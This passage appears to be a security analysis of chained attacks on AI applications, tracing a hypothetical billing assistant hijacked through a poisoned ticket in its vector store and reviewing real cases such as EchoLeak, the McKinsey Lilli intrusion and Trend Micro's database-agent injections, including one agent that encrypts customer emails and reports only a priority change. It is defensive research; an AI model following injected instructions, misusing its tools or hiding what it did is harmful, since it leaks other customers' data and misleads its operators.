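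The exit channel is as important as the other links, but it is easy to overlook because the assistant is meant to reply to customers. Without `reply_to_ticket`, the model might still fetch C's invoice and show it to the worker who asked about A. That would be an incident, since the worker had no right to see the invoice, but B would get nothing. Removing the tool may also leave other exits open. In NVIDIA's example, the model puts stolen text into a web address, and the victim's browser sends that text to the attacker's server when it displays the answer. A worker could also paste the assistant's draft into a reply without noticing the extra charges in it.

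Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a shorter test for the same danger. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) summarizes it as three requirements for data theft through a language model: exposure to untrusted input, access to sensitive data and a way to communicate with the outside. The billing assistant has all three. The test is useful because anyone can apply it in a few minutes without knowing how the application works inside. But the result is the same whether the assistant can read 40 companies' invoices or 4,000, because the test doesn't cover whose data the assistant may fetch for whom.

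### The same weaknesses in another order

In the attack on the billing firm, the attacker exploits the vector store first and the missing authorization check near the end, but each weakness can be exploited at any point where its preconditions hold.

Suppose the portal lets customers comment on their tickets, but the API checks only that the customer is logged in, not that the ticket is theirs. This is broken object-level authorization on a write, and it lets B put instructions in a comment on A's ticket. The ingestion program copies the comment into the store and labels it with A's name. When a worker asks about A, the search returns the comment, and the model reads B's instructions as part of A's ticket. Here the missing check is the first step of the attack, because it lets B plant the text used for the injection.

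This order is worse for the firm in one respect, because the comment is labeled A and so passes a tenant filter. A survey of attacks on AI agents, also titled *SoK*, uses the term "cross-tool pivot" for attacks in which one tool is used to set up an attack through another. In one of its examples, a code-execution tool writes a file that later influences a file-reading tool. The comment function has the same role here as the code-execution tool, but it is triggered by an ordinary API request rather than by a model.

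A leak from the vector store can also come before an attack on the API. For example, another company might let customers search a shared help assistant and have an API that returns any invoice to anyone who supplies its number. The attack in *API 01:2023 — Broken object level authorization* starts with a guessed identifier, so the company uses long random invoice numbers to prevent guessing. A customer then asks the assistant about billing errors, and it quotes another customer's ticket, including the invoice number. The customer who asked sends that number to the API and receives the invoice. This attack needs no prompt injection, because the model only answers a question from the texts it receives.

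A graph can also contain a loop. If the billing firm's ingestion program copies the assistant's replies into the store along with the tickets, an injected model can write new instructions into a reply, and a later search can return them. After that, deleting B's original ticket doesn't end the attack.

### Kill chains for AI applications

Security teams often describe an attack as a kill chain, the series of stages a typical attacker goes through. An attack graph instead shows which particular weakness makes the next step possible. The two recent kill chains for AI applications divide the theft at the billing firm differently.

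| Step in the theft | NVIDIA's AI kill chain | The promptware kill chain |
|---|---|---|
| B's ticket enters the store and then the prompt | Poison and persist | Initial access and persistence |
| The model obeys | Hijack | Privilege escalation, if the model would otherwise refuse |
| The service account fetches C's invoice | Hijack | Part of actions on objective |
| The reply reaches B | Impact | Actions on objective |

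NVIDIA's version has five stages: recon, poison, hijack, persist and impact. A loop called iterate/pivot covers attacks that use agents to reach more data or users. In its example, an attacker learns that an application copies posts from a developer forum into its vector store, and plants a hidden instruction in a post. Another user's question retrieves the post, and the model prepares related documents to be sent out. NVIDIA notes that persistence is automatic here because the post stays in the store.

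At the recon stage, B has to suspect that an assistant reads tickets and can reply to them, a condition that the graph of the billing firm left out. Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, reports that Akamai studied more than 170 real assistants and found that some refuse to give up sensitive information but still reveal their tools, limits and sources. Akamai has an interest in this finding because it plans to sell a detector for such probing, but the advice to look for early signs is sensible. B couldn't question the billing assistant this way and could only file harmless tickets and study the replies.

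Brodt and colleagues propose the other model. They define "promptware" as input that makes a language model behave like malware inside an application. Their chain has seven stages: initial access, privilege escalation, reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, lateral movement, and actions on objective. Command and control means the attacker can send new orders to the hijacked application, and lateral movement means the attack spreads to other users or systems.

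*The Promptware Kill Chain* puts reconnaissance after initial access, because the injected text can make the model examine what is in its prompt and which tools it has. B's ticket does a little of this by leaving the model to find an invoice number that B couldn't have known when writing the ticket. This order suits an attacker who has to write the injected text without testing the application first, while NVIDIA's suits one who can test it beforehand.

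Privilege escalation is the stage most likely to be misread in the billing firm example. In ordinary computer security, the term means gaining rights that an account didn't have, but Brodt and colleagues use it for jailbreaking, which means getting the model to do something its training or instructions forbid. B's ticket contains only requests for everyday tasks, so the attack may need no jailbreak. It does involve escalation in the ordinary sense, from B's rights to those of the service account, but neither framework has a separate stage for that step. NVIDIA puts it under hijack, as a tool call with parameters the attacker chose. A team that assigned its defenses stage by stage could therefore cover every stage without checking whether the API identifies the user each request is made for.

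Brodt and colleagues also counted how many of their stages were covered in each of 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. In their breakdown by period, 22 covered four or more stages, though the abstract gives the figure as at least 21.

| Period | Cases | Cases with four or more stages |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 7 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 15 |

Brodt and colleagues conclude that attacks have grown from simple exploits into longer campaigns. The trend is probably real, but part of it may come from changes in the products being attacked. Any attack through a stored document counts as persistent, so the number of stages rises as more products keep documents and memories, even if attackers become no more skillful. The cases are also a selection of prominent ones, many of them demonstrations by researchers, and only three from 2023 serve as the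 baseline. No case covered more than five stages, and only two had command and control through prompts alone.

The number of stages is also a poor guide to harm. Under the written definitions, the theft at the billing firm covers three stages: initial access, persistence and actions on objective. It covers four if overriding the application's instructions counts as escalation, as the paper's classification of similar cases suggests. Limiting the service account to one worker's 40 customers would put 99% of the companies out of the attacker's reach in that session without changing the number of stages.

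## Documented attacks that cross the lists

The billing firm is invented, but researchers have attacked real products by combining weaknesses from different OWASP lists. None of the published attacks follows the billing firm's full path. The researchers were looking for flaws, not data to sell. Most work for companies that sell security, so it matters whether anyone else confirms their findings.

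### A business name that ran as code

In *How I Made an AI Steal Session Tokens for Me*, the security researcher ferreiraklet describes an attack on an online dashboard where companies manage their properties, files and finances. Each company can ask an AI assistant about its own business. The attacker needed only a free account.

The chat page's developers had invented a small markup language, and the page turned any of that markup in the model's answer into working page elements. ferreiraklet asked the assistant to repeat a piece of markup that contained code, and the browser ran the code. This is improper output handling (LLM10:2026). On its own, the flaw was not yet a practical attack, because a victim would have had to type the same unusual request.

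To affect other users, ferreiraklet needed to put text into data that the assistant would read on their behalf. A separate service stored the business records under consecutive numbers. While editing record 4148, the researcher changed the number in the request to 4149, and the service updated that record, which belonged to another tenant. This was BOLA on a write, because the service never checked who owned the record. The fields the researcher could change included the business name.

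The complete attack had five steps:

1. The attacker replaces the victim's business name with markup that contains code.
2. The victim logs in and asks the assistant an everyday question, such as what is on the calendar for the business.
3. The assistant looks up the business name and repeats it in the answer.
4. The chat page turns the name into code, which runs in the victim's browser.
5. The code copies the victim's session token, the string that proves the victim has logged in, and sends it to the attacker's server.

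The token was valid for 30 days, and anyone who held it could read and change the victim's business data.

As in the example where company B comments on company A's ticket, a missing check lets the attacker plant text in the victim's own data. But here the planted text, a business name, contained no instruction for the model, and the assistant was supposed to mention it. Strictly speaking, the attack involves no prompt injection, because a model that ignored every hidden instruction would still have repeated the name.

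The only source for this account is the researcher ferreiraklet, who doesn't name the company or mention a fix, and seems to have acted as the victim in the final test. It is unclear whether record 4149 belonged to a real customer or to a second test account. The attack is plausible because each step uses a known type of fault and the steps fit together, but outsiders can't check it.

### A conversation link sent to an administrator

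Quarkslab also used FailMed AI, its deliberately vulnerable medical assistant, to reconstruct an attack from a red-team exercise for a real customer, whose identity it wanted to protect. In the original attack, Quarkslab's researchers started with a low-privilege account on the customer's production system and ended up with an administrator's account. They used a different model in the reconstruction because the original was no longer available, so the exercise probably took place well before the article was published.

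The application put no limit on prompts, so the researchers could run a large set of ready-made tests and see which ones the model mishandled. They found that the chat page loaded images from addresses in the model's replies. With the right prompt, the model would put a summary of a patient's data in such an address, and the browser would send it to an outside server. This worked, but it required the patient to submit the attacker's prompt, so the researchers kept looking.

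Next the researchers got the model to repeat a short script, and the page ran it. The site lacked a proper content security policy, which restricts the scripts a browser may run. The script could also read the session cookie, because the developers had not turned on the setting that hides it from scripts. At this point the researchers could steal only their own session.

The researchers used BOLA to reach other users. Each conversation's URL contained a predictable number, and the server returned the conversation to any logged-in user who requested it. The application had no share button, but anyone could copy the URL and send it. When an administrator opened the link, the script in the stored reply ran in the administrator's browser and sent the session cookie to the researchers, which gave them full control of the platform.

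The missing authorization check let the victim open the attacker's record, which is how the attacker's content reached the victim. BOLA attacks ordinarily let the attacker open the victim's record, so a tester who thinks of BOLA only as a way to steal data could miss this use of it.

Quarkslab recommended validating and encoding every model response before displaying it, a strict content security policy, and an authorization check on shared conversations. It put output handling first with good reason, because administrators who review flagged conversations might open such a link, and a correct authorization check would presumably let them in. The check would therefore protect other patients but not the administrator's account, which mattered most.

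Quarkslab's description of the individual flaws as "modest" seems too mild for the unchecked conversation numbers, which on their own exposed patients' chats to every other user. As in ferreiraklet's case, the account has a single source. Quarkslab doesn't name the customer or report whether the customer applied the fixes.

### CodeWall's intrusion into McKinsey's Lilli

Lilli is the internal assistant that staff at the consulting firm McKinsey use to search more than 100,000 documents. On February 28, 2026, an AI agent built by the security startup CodeWall broke into it without a login. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* gives the main account.

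The agent started from API documentation that McKinsey had left public. It covered more than 200 endpoints, 22 of which required no authentication. One of the 22 recorded users' searches in a database. Lilli's developers had parameterized the values in each request but pasted the field names directly into the database command, so an attacker could alter the command by altering a field name. Database error messages repeated those names, and the agent used the errors to work out the command's structure. After fifteen attempts, it was receiving live data.

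CodeWall reports that the agent then combined the SQL injection with BOLA to read individual employees' search histories. The whole attack took two hours, and CodeWall's founder, Price, told the technology site The Stack that it used $20 worth of model tokens. He added that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years.

The figures that made the case famous are less certain than the flaw itself.

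| What CodeWall reports | What limits the claim |
|---|---|
| 46.5 million chat messages, readable without a login | CodeWall gives no count of the messages its agent read |
| 728,000 files, with links for downloading them | A person close to McKinsey says the files were stored separately |
| 3.68 million document chunks from Lilli's knowledge base | CodeWall is the only source |
| 95 sets of prompts and model settings | CodeWall is the only source |
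| Read and write access to the whole production database | McKinsey confirms a vulnerability but not its extent |

The Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws* quotes a source as saying the files were "never at risk". CodeWall told the newspaper that its agent stopped trying to access files by itself once it had found the problems.

Kiledjian, in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform*, considers the vulnerability credible but the claimed scope unproven. He mainly objects that CodeWall does not clearly distinguish between the data an attacker could have reached, the data the agent opened, and the data it copied. An attacker can learn that a table has 46.5 million rows without reading a single message. CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof that would show which of the three each number refers to.

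McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) reports that the company fixed the issue within hours and that an investigation with an outside forensics firm found no evidence that this researcher or any other unauthorized party had accessed client data or confidential client information. The statement covers only client information and doesn't address whether the agent read employees' messages, so McKinsey and CodeWall may both be right. Their accounts would conflict only if the agent had opened many of the messages, since CodeWall says staff use Lilli to discuss client work.

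According to CodeWall's timeline, it emailed McKinsey on March 1. On March 2, McKinsey closed the unauthenticated endpoints, took its development environment offline and blocked public access to the API documentation. CodeWall published on March 9. Kiledjian thinks nine days was too short for a full forensic review, and he questions whether a general disclosure policy allows anyone to explore a production database. Price told The Stack that CodeWall regarded the policy as authorization. He also said McKinsey's team proofread and amended the post before agreeing on a publication date. Price is the only source for that claim. If it is accurate, McKinsey had a chance to object to the figures.

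#### What write access would have allowed

The most alarming risk was a change to Lilli's system prompts, the standing instructions for its model, which were in the database that the agent could reach. CodeWall points out that an attacker could have rewritten them with one command and so changed the answers that 43,000 employees received. The attacker could have distorted financial advice, removed safety instructions or made the model embed confidential details in text that consultants would paste into documents for clients. CodeWall doesn't claim to have changed a prompt. It says a change would leave no trace in the logs, but Kiledjian rejects this as too absolute because whether a change leaves a trace depends on how the company audits its database.

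Some reports refer to "95 writable system prompts", a phrase from a security director at another company, whom The Stack quotes. CodeWall itself reports 95 configurations across 12 types of model, including model settings as well as prompts, and says separately that the SQL injection allowed writing. The phrase combines these two statements and is slightly stronger than either.

The model had no role in the break-in, and nobody injected a prompt. D'Angelo, in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, therefore reads the case as an ordinary application breach that happened to reach an AI system. The agent entered through an API and reached the document chunks, the reverse of the attack on the billing firm, in which company B plants a chunk to reach the API. D'Angelo also notes that someone with write access could edit the metadata that controls retrieval. An attacker who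 did that could have continued from the API through the store to the model, but CodeWall reports no such step.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak is the best-known attack to work through prompt injection and retrieval without any fault in an API. Researchers at Aim Labs found it in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that uses a user's emails and documents to answer questions. The attacker only had to send the victim an email.

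*EchoLeak* (2025) describes an attack on Microsoft's Copilot that began with an email containing instructions for the assistant. Copilot could later retrieve the email into the same prompt as internal company material. The model followed the instructions and put private data into the address of an image, which the browser loaded automatically. The paper classes this as a zero-click attack because the victim never had to click on anything. The attack also got past Microsoft's filter for injected prompts, its removal of outside links and its list of approved web addresses.

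According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, EchoLeak could extract anything in Copilot's context, and it exploited design flaws typical of assistants that use RAG. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison says he had already seen similar attacks in a dozen products, usually with a link that the victim had to click. EchoLeak differed mainly in sending the data out automatically.

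EchoLeak needed no BOLA because Copilot was already working with the victim's own rights, so an authorization check on each document it read would have passed. Delegated identity of this kind, which the billing firm lacks, therefore doesn't prevent an attacker from stealing whatever the assistant's user is allowed to see. For a senior executive, that could be most of the company's confidential information.

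EchoLeak is also the best-confirmed case here. Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May and published an advisory in June. *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*, in The Hacker News, quotes the advisory as describing "AI command injection" that let an unauthorized attacker disclose information. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Customers did not have to do anything, and there is no evidence that anyone used the flaw to steal data.

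### Trend Micro's database agents

The work closest to the billing firm is a series by Trend Micro, a security company that publishes this research under the name TrendAI. In *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, Park uses the term "return-to-tool" for indirect prompt injection that makes an agent use its approved tools against the people it serves. Park compares it to return-oriented programming, in which an attacker builds an attack from pieces of code already in a program. Each of the series' three scenarios involves an agent connected to a database.

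#### Stolen access tokens

TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II* begins with a simulated company whose agent answers support tickets. Customers can read the agent's comments, which are stored in a database. That database also has a table of access tokens and keys that the agent's service account can read but customers can't. The agent reaches the database through a connector that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of giving models access to tools. The connector is supposed to be read-only.

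An attacker files a ticket that looks like an internal procedure. The agent reads it and makes two tool calls, one to fetch all the tokens and one to write them into the comments on the attacker's ticket. The second call succeeds because a known flaw in the connector lets a query leave read-only mode. The attacker opens the ticket on the support page and collects the tokens.

Apart from the database flaw, this attack is nearly the same as the one on the billing firm. A customer's ticket steers an agent that has a service account's access, and the data leaves in a reply to the customer. But this path has no vector store. The agent reads every ticket as it arrives, so the attacker doesn't have to write one that a similarity search will select.

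The attacker may not need the database flaw either. The agent's normal job includes answering in the comments, so it must have some permitted way to write there, which TrendAI doesn't describe. If the agent could post the tokens that way, the read-only mode would have given no protection even with the flaw fixed.

The flaw was in a real connector, a Docker image (a ready-to-run software package) with more than 100,000 downloads. Its original developer had retired the underlying code in July 2025, and the monitoring company Datadog published the flaw that August. TrendAI reported to Docker on January 28, 2026 that the image was still available. Docker confirmed the finding two days later and then removed the image. TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part III* states that more than a year passed between publication and removal, but the dates in Part II give a gap of about half a year.

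Park writes that anyone running the image without further protection is likely exposed. The number of downloads doesn't establish how many companies are exposed, because automated systems often download the same image repeatedly. The attack also requires an agent that reads text from outsiders and an account that can open a table of secrets.

#### Encrypted email addresses

In another simulation, a scheduled agent with permission to update the database reads each new ticket and assigns it a priority. A hostile ticket makes the agent encrypt every customer's email address with a password the attacker chose. The agent then sets the ticket's priority as usual and reports only the priority change.

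The attacker steals nothing here, so they don't need a way to send data out. Customers are immediately unable to log in or reset their passwords by email. The company may be able to recover the password from the database's logs if it has kept them long enough.

TrendAI tested each draft of the ticket on the live agent and needed seven versions before one worked reliably. An outsider would have had to file those drafts as real tickets and guess why they failed. The recorded attack used GPT-4o. TrendAI repeated it on five other models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which are now well behind the models in the benchmark table at resisting injection. TrendAI gives no success rates for them, so the test shows that the attack was possible on that generation of models but is weak evidence about current ones.

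#### Other customers' passports

In the last scenario, customers upload a picture of their passport for an identity check, and an agent extracts the details and saves them in a table. The attacker hides instructions in the picture, and the agent follows them. Trend Micro says that in the demonstration the agent then reads and writes data across different customers' records. Park tested 13 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and reports full or partial success against nearly every developer's models.

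This scenario comes closest to BOLA. In the token scenario, the company could have denied the agent access to the table, because answering tickets doesn't require it. The passport agent needs the passport table, but only the row of the customer it is serving, and table-level permissions can't enforce that limit. TrendAI recommends row-level security, with which the database limits a session to one customer's rows. The same request from the hijacked agent would then return only one passport.

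TrendAI traces all three attacks to a "privilege gap", meaning the agent has much broader access than the person whose text it processes. This is the confused deputy problem again. As with the billing firm's invoice 31077, whether the passport fault is BOLA depends on whether the agent and the database count as one system. The database enforced the rules it had, so the record check was missing only if the two are treated as one system. The agent also sends commands directly to a database instead of calling an API with a record number.

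Docker confirms the flaw in the connector, but TrendAI is the only source for the attacks. TrendAI calls the three settings production environments, although it introduces the token scenario as a simulation. None of the articles reports an attacker using the method against a real company.

### Which weaknesses each case contains

| Case | Prompt injection | Vector store weakness | BOLA | Confirmation besides the finder |
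|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business name run as code | No, the model only repeated data | No | Yes, on a write | None |
| Quarkslab's customer | Yes, direct | No | Yes, on conversations | None |
| McKinsey's Lilli | No | Yes, exposed chunks | Yes, on search histories | McKinsey confirms a vulnerability |
| EchoLeak | Yes, indirect | Yes, retrieval mixed an outsider's email with private data | No | Microsoft |
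| Trend Micro, tokens | Yes, indirect | No | No, the agent had a whole table it didn't need | Docker, for the connector's flaw |
| Trend Micro, email addresses | Yes, indirect | No | Arguably, on a write | None |
| Trend Micro, passports | Yes, indirect | No | Yes, if agent and database count as one system | None |

Each pair of weaknesses occurs in at least one case, but no case combines all three. In Lilli's case, BOLA gave CodeWall's agent search histories and not the chunks, so the two weaknesses were not consecutive steps.

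There appears to be no public account of an attack in which hostile text passes through a vector store, takes control of a model and reaches another party's records through an API that doesn't check access to them. The obvious place to look is OWASP's exploit roundups, which appear every few months. The roundup for the second quarter of 2026 has six selected cases. According to OWASP's summary, they involve coding tools, browser agents and other AI integrations, and the trouble came from everyday input or from access that someone had given the AI. The third-quarter roundup covers selected major incidents. Neither summary mentions the full path, but this is weak evidence that no public account exists, because short summaries leave out most of the details of each case and OWASP doesn't present the roundups as complete.

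#### Rarity

The full path may be uncommon. It requires an assistant that outsiders can't use, a store that mixes their text with other people's, and a service account with broad access. If one of these is missing, the attacker either fails or has a shorter route. CodeWall's agent didn't need to deceive a model because it could query the database. EchoLeak didn't need BOLA because Copilot could already read what the attacker wanted. The TrendAI agents read each ticket directly. Researchers and criminals tend to stop at the first route that works, so three-link attacks would rarely be documented even if many systems were vulnerable to them.

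The weaknesses these attacks combine don't seem rare, however. SC Media, reporting on OWASP's roundup for the first quarter of 2026, notes that attackers were exploiting identity, the software that coordinates agents, and supply chains, and that many of the risks came from misconfiguration and excessive permissions. A typical example of excessive permissions is a service account that can read every invoice.

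#### Confidentiality

Companies rarely publish attacks on their internal tools, where the full path is most likely to exist. Two of the cases above have anonymous targets, and Quarkslab could publish its case only by rebuilding it in a lab. Microsoft and Docker distribute products to many organizations, so a flaw in one of those products leads to a public fix. The billing firm, however, could repair its assistant without telling anyone outside the company. Lilli is an exception, and it became public because an uninvited tester had found the flaw and wanted to write about it.

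A firm also can't disclose an attack it hasn't noticed, and it might never record an incident if the attack leaves only routine log entries.

#### Classification

Such cases are hard to find in AI incident databases. The AI Incident Database covers the Lilli intrusion as *Incident 1412*. An automatic classifier listed AI as the main cause and gave the incident only one security label, "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks", so someone searching the labels for authorization failures would not find it. The short description mentions neither SQL injection nor BOLA, and the only attached report is CodeWall's post.

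The OECD's *AI Agent Breaches McKinsey's Internal AI Platform, Exposing Sensitive Data* (2026) classifies the event as one AI system attacking another. Its AI-generated summary presents as fact CodeWall's claim that the agent gained access to 46.5 million messages, without mentioning the doubts about it. The summary also states that "no client data was compromised", but McKinsey said only that it had found no evidence of access.

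A larger index, emmanuelgjr's *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, has the same limitation. It maps more than 7,000 entries to OWASP's LLM and agentic lists and to frameworks from NIST and MITRE. OWASP's third-quarter roundup uses the same two OWASP lists. Neither includes the API list, so a case with all three links could be classified under prompt injection and vector weaknesses but not under BOLA. Differences in vocabulary add to the difficulty, since ferreiraklet and CodeWall write IDOR while TrendAI writes about a privilege gap.

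Classification alone probably doesn't explain the absence of a three-link attack. A single label can hide the other links in a published case, but a striking three-link attack would likely have attracted articles that describe it in full, as Lilli and EchoLeak did. A lesser-known one could still be among the 7,000 entries, filed under one label.

Shorter routes and confidentiality together are the more convincing explanation. An attacker needs all three links mainly when the assistant is closed to outsiders, which is also when a company has the least reason to report an attack. The public record therefore can't establish how often the full path occurs, but it does show that each step from one link to the next is possible. EchoLeak went from retrieved text to a hijacked model, and the passport agent went from a hijacked model to other customers' records. No published test has yet combined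 both steps in one system.

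## Why a review scoped to one list misses the path

No public case contains all three links, so a company can't learn from the record whether its own assistant has such a path. It has to test the assistant, and the result depends on what the testers include. The argument that a review built around one OWASP list can miss the path has four premises:

1. OWASP's lists sort risks by the kind of component that has them.
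2. Companies often limit a review to one list.
3. Reviewers assume that everything outside their scope works properly.
4. Reviewers rate each finding on its own.

If all four are true, the billing firm could pass separate reviews of its assistant and its API, and company B could still steal invoices.

### Evidence for the premises

OWASP has separate lists for web applications, APIs, LLM applications and agents. CrowdStrike, a security company, describes the LLM list as a parallel to the web list. It counts access control gaps as web risks, and model behavior, exposed context and tool invocation as LLM risks. These categories overlap, because a tool call can involve both kinds of risk, and the LLM list's entry on Excessive Agency largely concerns permissions.

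Evidence that companies limit reviews to a single list is thin. It comes from firms that sell software or testing and from sites that advise buyers, and nobody seems to have surveyed what reviews companies commission. TrustAtlas' *LLM08* lists questions for buyers to ask a vendor, all based on the entry for vector weaknesses. They cover how the vendor separates tenants in its vector store, whether it encrypts embeddings, who can reach the administrative functions and whether it has tested for embedding inversion. The billing firm could answer most of them well if it added a tenant filter and encrypted its embeddings, but none of them covers whose rights the assistant uses when it calls another system.

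Superblocks compares the LLM list with the agentic one in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* and says the right scope determines "which framework governs your testing", which implies that one framework is enough. Respan sells tests organized around the LLM list, but it warns that bad scoping can produce a clean result for parts of a system that nobody tested. It adds that an LLM application is usually both an API client and an API server, so authorization matters on both sides. Conversely, Srivastava warns in *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)* that a conventional web penetration test may not reveal whether an attacker can manipulate the model or whether the retrieval system leaks. The article appears on the blog of a company that sells penetration tests and would profit from selling a second one.

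Some testers know about the overlap, and a company may well buy both kinds of test. The company can still miss the path if nobody combines the two reports.

Testers assume that other components are sound, without direct evidence, because they have access to only part of the system. A tester with only a chat window sees the assistant's answers but not the rule the API applies. An API tester has customer logins and the API's documentation, where the service account looks like one of the firm's own trusted programs. Careful testers record such gaps, and Respan advises them to report untested categories as untested. The danger is greatest when a report omits its exclusions or the people who approve the release don't read them.

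### What each reviewer sees of the billing firm

In the attack on the billing firm, B starts with only a customer account (S0). B's text enters a worker's prompt (S1), B gains influence over the tool calls (S2), C's invoice enters the prompt (S3), and the invoice appears on a page B can read (S4). Suppose one reviewer works from the LLM list and assumes the billing API is sound, while another works from the API list and assumes the assistant is a trusted program.

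| Review | Steps the reviewer can confirm | Positions B can reach from S0 |
|---|---|---|
| LLM list only | S0 to S1, S1 to S2, S3 to S4 | S1, S2 |
| API list only | S2 to S3 | None |
| Both, with the findings combined | All four | S1, S2, S3, S4 |

The LLM reviewer notices that the reply tool will post anything on any ticket. But that step starts at S3, and as far as this reviewer knows, the API would not return C's invoice. The API reviewer finds only one step, which starts at S2, and has no reason to think an outsider can reach S2. In the table, the API reviewer reports the service account's broad access, but many testers wouldn't. The LLM reviewer could have found the missing step under Excessive Agency, but only by checking what the API returns to the service account.

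The portal passes the standard two-account test. Adding the service account as a third login would not change the result, because the test requires a record that the account must not see, and the firm's rules let the service account see every invoice. When the API returned the invoice, the tester would see the response as correct.

The wording of the API list may also lead testers to overlook the assistant. OWASP asks for authorization checks in every function that reaches data "using an ID from the user". On the assistant's route, the ID comes from the model and arrives in a request from the firm's own software, so a tester who looks for IDs in customers' requests won't find it.

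### Severity scores for a chain of findings

A company that commissions both reviews still has to decide which findings to fix first, and many use a severity score. The standard one is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. FIRST, an association of incident response teams, maintains CVSS and designed it to rate individual vulnerabilities, but FIRST's user guide also allows analysts to score a chain. The analyst combines the ease of exploiting the first vulnerability with the impact of the one it leads to, and lists the separate scores beside the combined one. Chain scoring is guidance and not a formal part of CVSS, so a report that rates every finding alone still follows the standard.

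In CVSS version 3.1, when the flaw and the damage are in the same component, the base score is the sum of an exploitability score and an impact score, rounded up to one decimal place. The exploitability score is 8.22 multiplied by four weights, which reflect the attacker's access route, the difficulty of the attack, the privileges it requires and whether another person has to do something. If the attack causes only one kind of harm, the impact score is 6.42 × 0.22 for low impact and 6.42 × 0.56 for high impact.

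Suppose the LLM reviewer reports that a customer's ticket can steer the assistant and, taking the API to be sound, counts only a slightly wrong answer as the harm. The attack works over a network (0.85), is difficult (0.44), requires a customer account (0.62) and requires a worker to ask a question (0.62). The score is

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.62 × 0.62 + 6.42 × 0.22 = 1.18 + 1.41 = 2.59,

which rounds up to 2.6. The API reviewer reports that the service account can read every invoice, but assumes that only someone who already controls the firm's software could misuse it. That attack is easy (0.77), requires high privileges (0.27) and needs no help from anyone else (0.85), which gives 1.23 + 3.60 = 4.83, or 4.9 after rounding.

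| Finding | Who could exploit it | Harm counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ticket can steer the assistant | A customer | A slightly wrong answer | 2.6 (low) |
| The service account can read every invoice | Someone who controls the firm's software | Stolen invoices | 4.9 (medium) |
| Both, as a chain | A customer | Stolen invoices | 4.8 (medium) |

The chain scores slightly lower than the API finding alone, although the attacker can now be any of 4,000 customers. An analyst could argue that the attack is easy, because B can keep filing tickets, and that the billing records are a separate component from the assistant, which changes the formula. With both changes, the score rises to 6.8, which is still medium because the high range begins at 7.0. The score would be the same if the attacker could reach 40 companies' invoices instead of 4,000, as long as the analyst rated both losses as high.

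Rating findings separately hides the path, but a combined score may not be enough to get it fixed. If the billing firm holds back a release only for high findings, the release goes ahead whether the findings are scored separately or together. A sentence in the report that names the attacker and the stolen data would probably do more to get the path fixed than the score would. Other chains do score high. EchoLeak's 9.3 covers the whole route from the attacker's email to the leaked data, and that attacker needed neither an account nor any action by the victim.

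OWASP also tends to rate risks one at a time. The Japanese translation of its BOLA entry, *API1:2023 オブジェクトレベル認可の不備 (Broken Object Level Authorization)*, rates the technical impact as moderate and leaves each company to assess the business impact. In BetaNews' *Does the new OWASP Top 10 accurately reflect the threats*, a practitioner interviewed about the API list says the listed attacks are "no longer standalone assaults" and that attackers combine them.

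The 2026 LLM list makes an exception for Hidden Context Exposure, the leak of instructions and other material that users aren't meant to see. According to Invicti, OWASP treats this entry as amplifying other risks. Its severity can range from informational to critical, depending on whether an attacker can use the leaked material to run code or extract data on a large scale. The same approach would suit the billing firm's service account, whose danger depends on who can steer the assistant.

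OWASP is also developing AIVSS, a scoring system for AI. An online profile of the foundation, *OWASP*, describes version 0.8, from March 2026, as the first AI-specific system to extend CVSS 4.0. A mapping file in OWASP's *GenAI Security Crosswalk* uses AIVSS to score risks from the agentic list with and without a person supervising the agent, and reports an "autonomy premium" of 1.79 points. These scores partly account for a flaw's context, but each still applies to a single entry.

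### OWASP's mappings between lists

OWASP doesn't claim that any of these lists is complete. Akamai reports that OWASP's release notes describe the API list as a "forward-looking awareness document" and state that it doesn't replace the others. In the introduction, quoted by SC Media, OWASP gives the list's main goal as educating people who develop and maintain APIs. According to Invicti, OWASP writes in the 2026 LLM list that neither that list nor the agentic one covers the full picture alone.

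A reader who accepts this still has to find out which other list to consult. The natural place to look would be the appendix that maps the 2026 LLM list to other frameworks. Invicti names all nine:

- three from MITRE: ATLAS, ATT&CK and CWE
- two from the American standards institute NIST: AI 600-1 and the AI Risk Management Framework
- three from OWASP: the agentic list, a list of data security risks for generative AI, and AIVSS
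- the AI Controls Matrix of the Cloud Security Alliance

Cyber Security News names eight of the same nine and omits only AIVSS. Neither account mentions the API list, and neither does OWASP's summary of the document, which gives a few of the frameworks as examples. Since Invicti's list already accounts for all nine places, the omission is probably real, but anyone relying on it should check the appendix itself. The CWE column could lead a reader indirectly to the API list, because CWE-639 describes much the same fault as BOLA, but the reader would have to know that already.

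OWASP's crosswalk is a larger set of mappings. Its April 2026 version connects 41 risks from the 2025 LLM list, the agentic list and the data security list to 20 frameworks. The other OWASP documents among these frameworks are a standard for verifying application security, a model for assessing the maturity of a company's security program, and a Top 10 for non-human identities such as service accounts. The API list is not included. The crosswalk therefore leads reviewers to advice about accounts like the assistant's, but not to the test that checks whose record an API returns.

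The crosswalk's format matters as much as the omission. OWASP describes every file in it as an answer to the same question, "which controls from framework X address vulnerability Y?" That helps a company show an auditor what it does about prompt injection, but it doesn't explain what an attacker can do after a successful injection. There is at least one exception, the file that maps the data security risks to MITRE ATLAS, which includes four complete attack chains.

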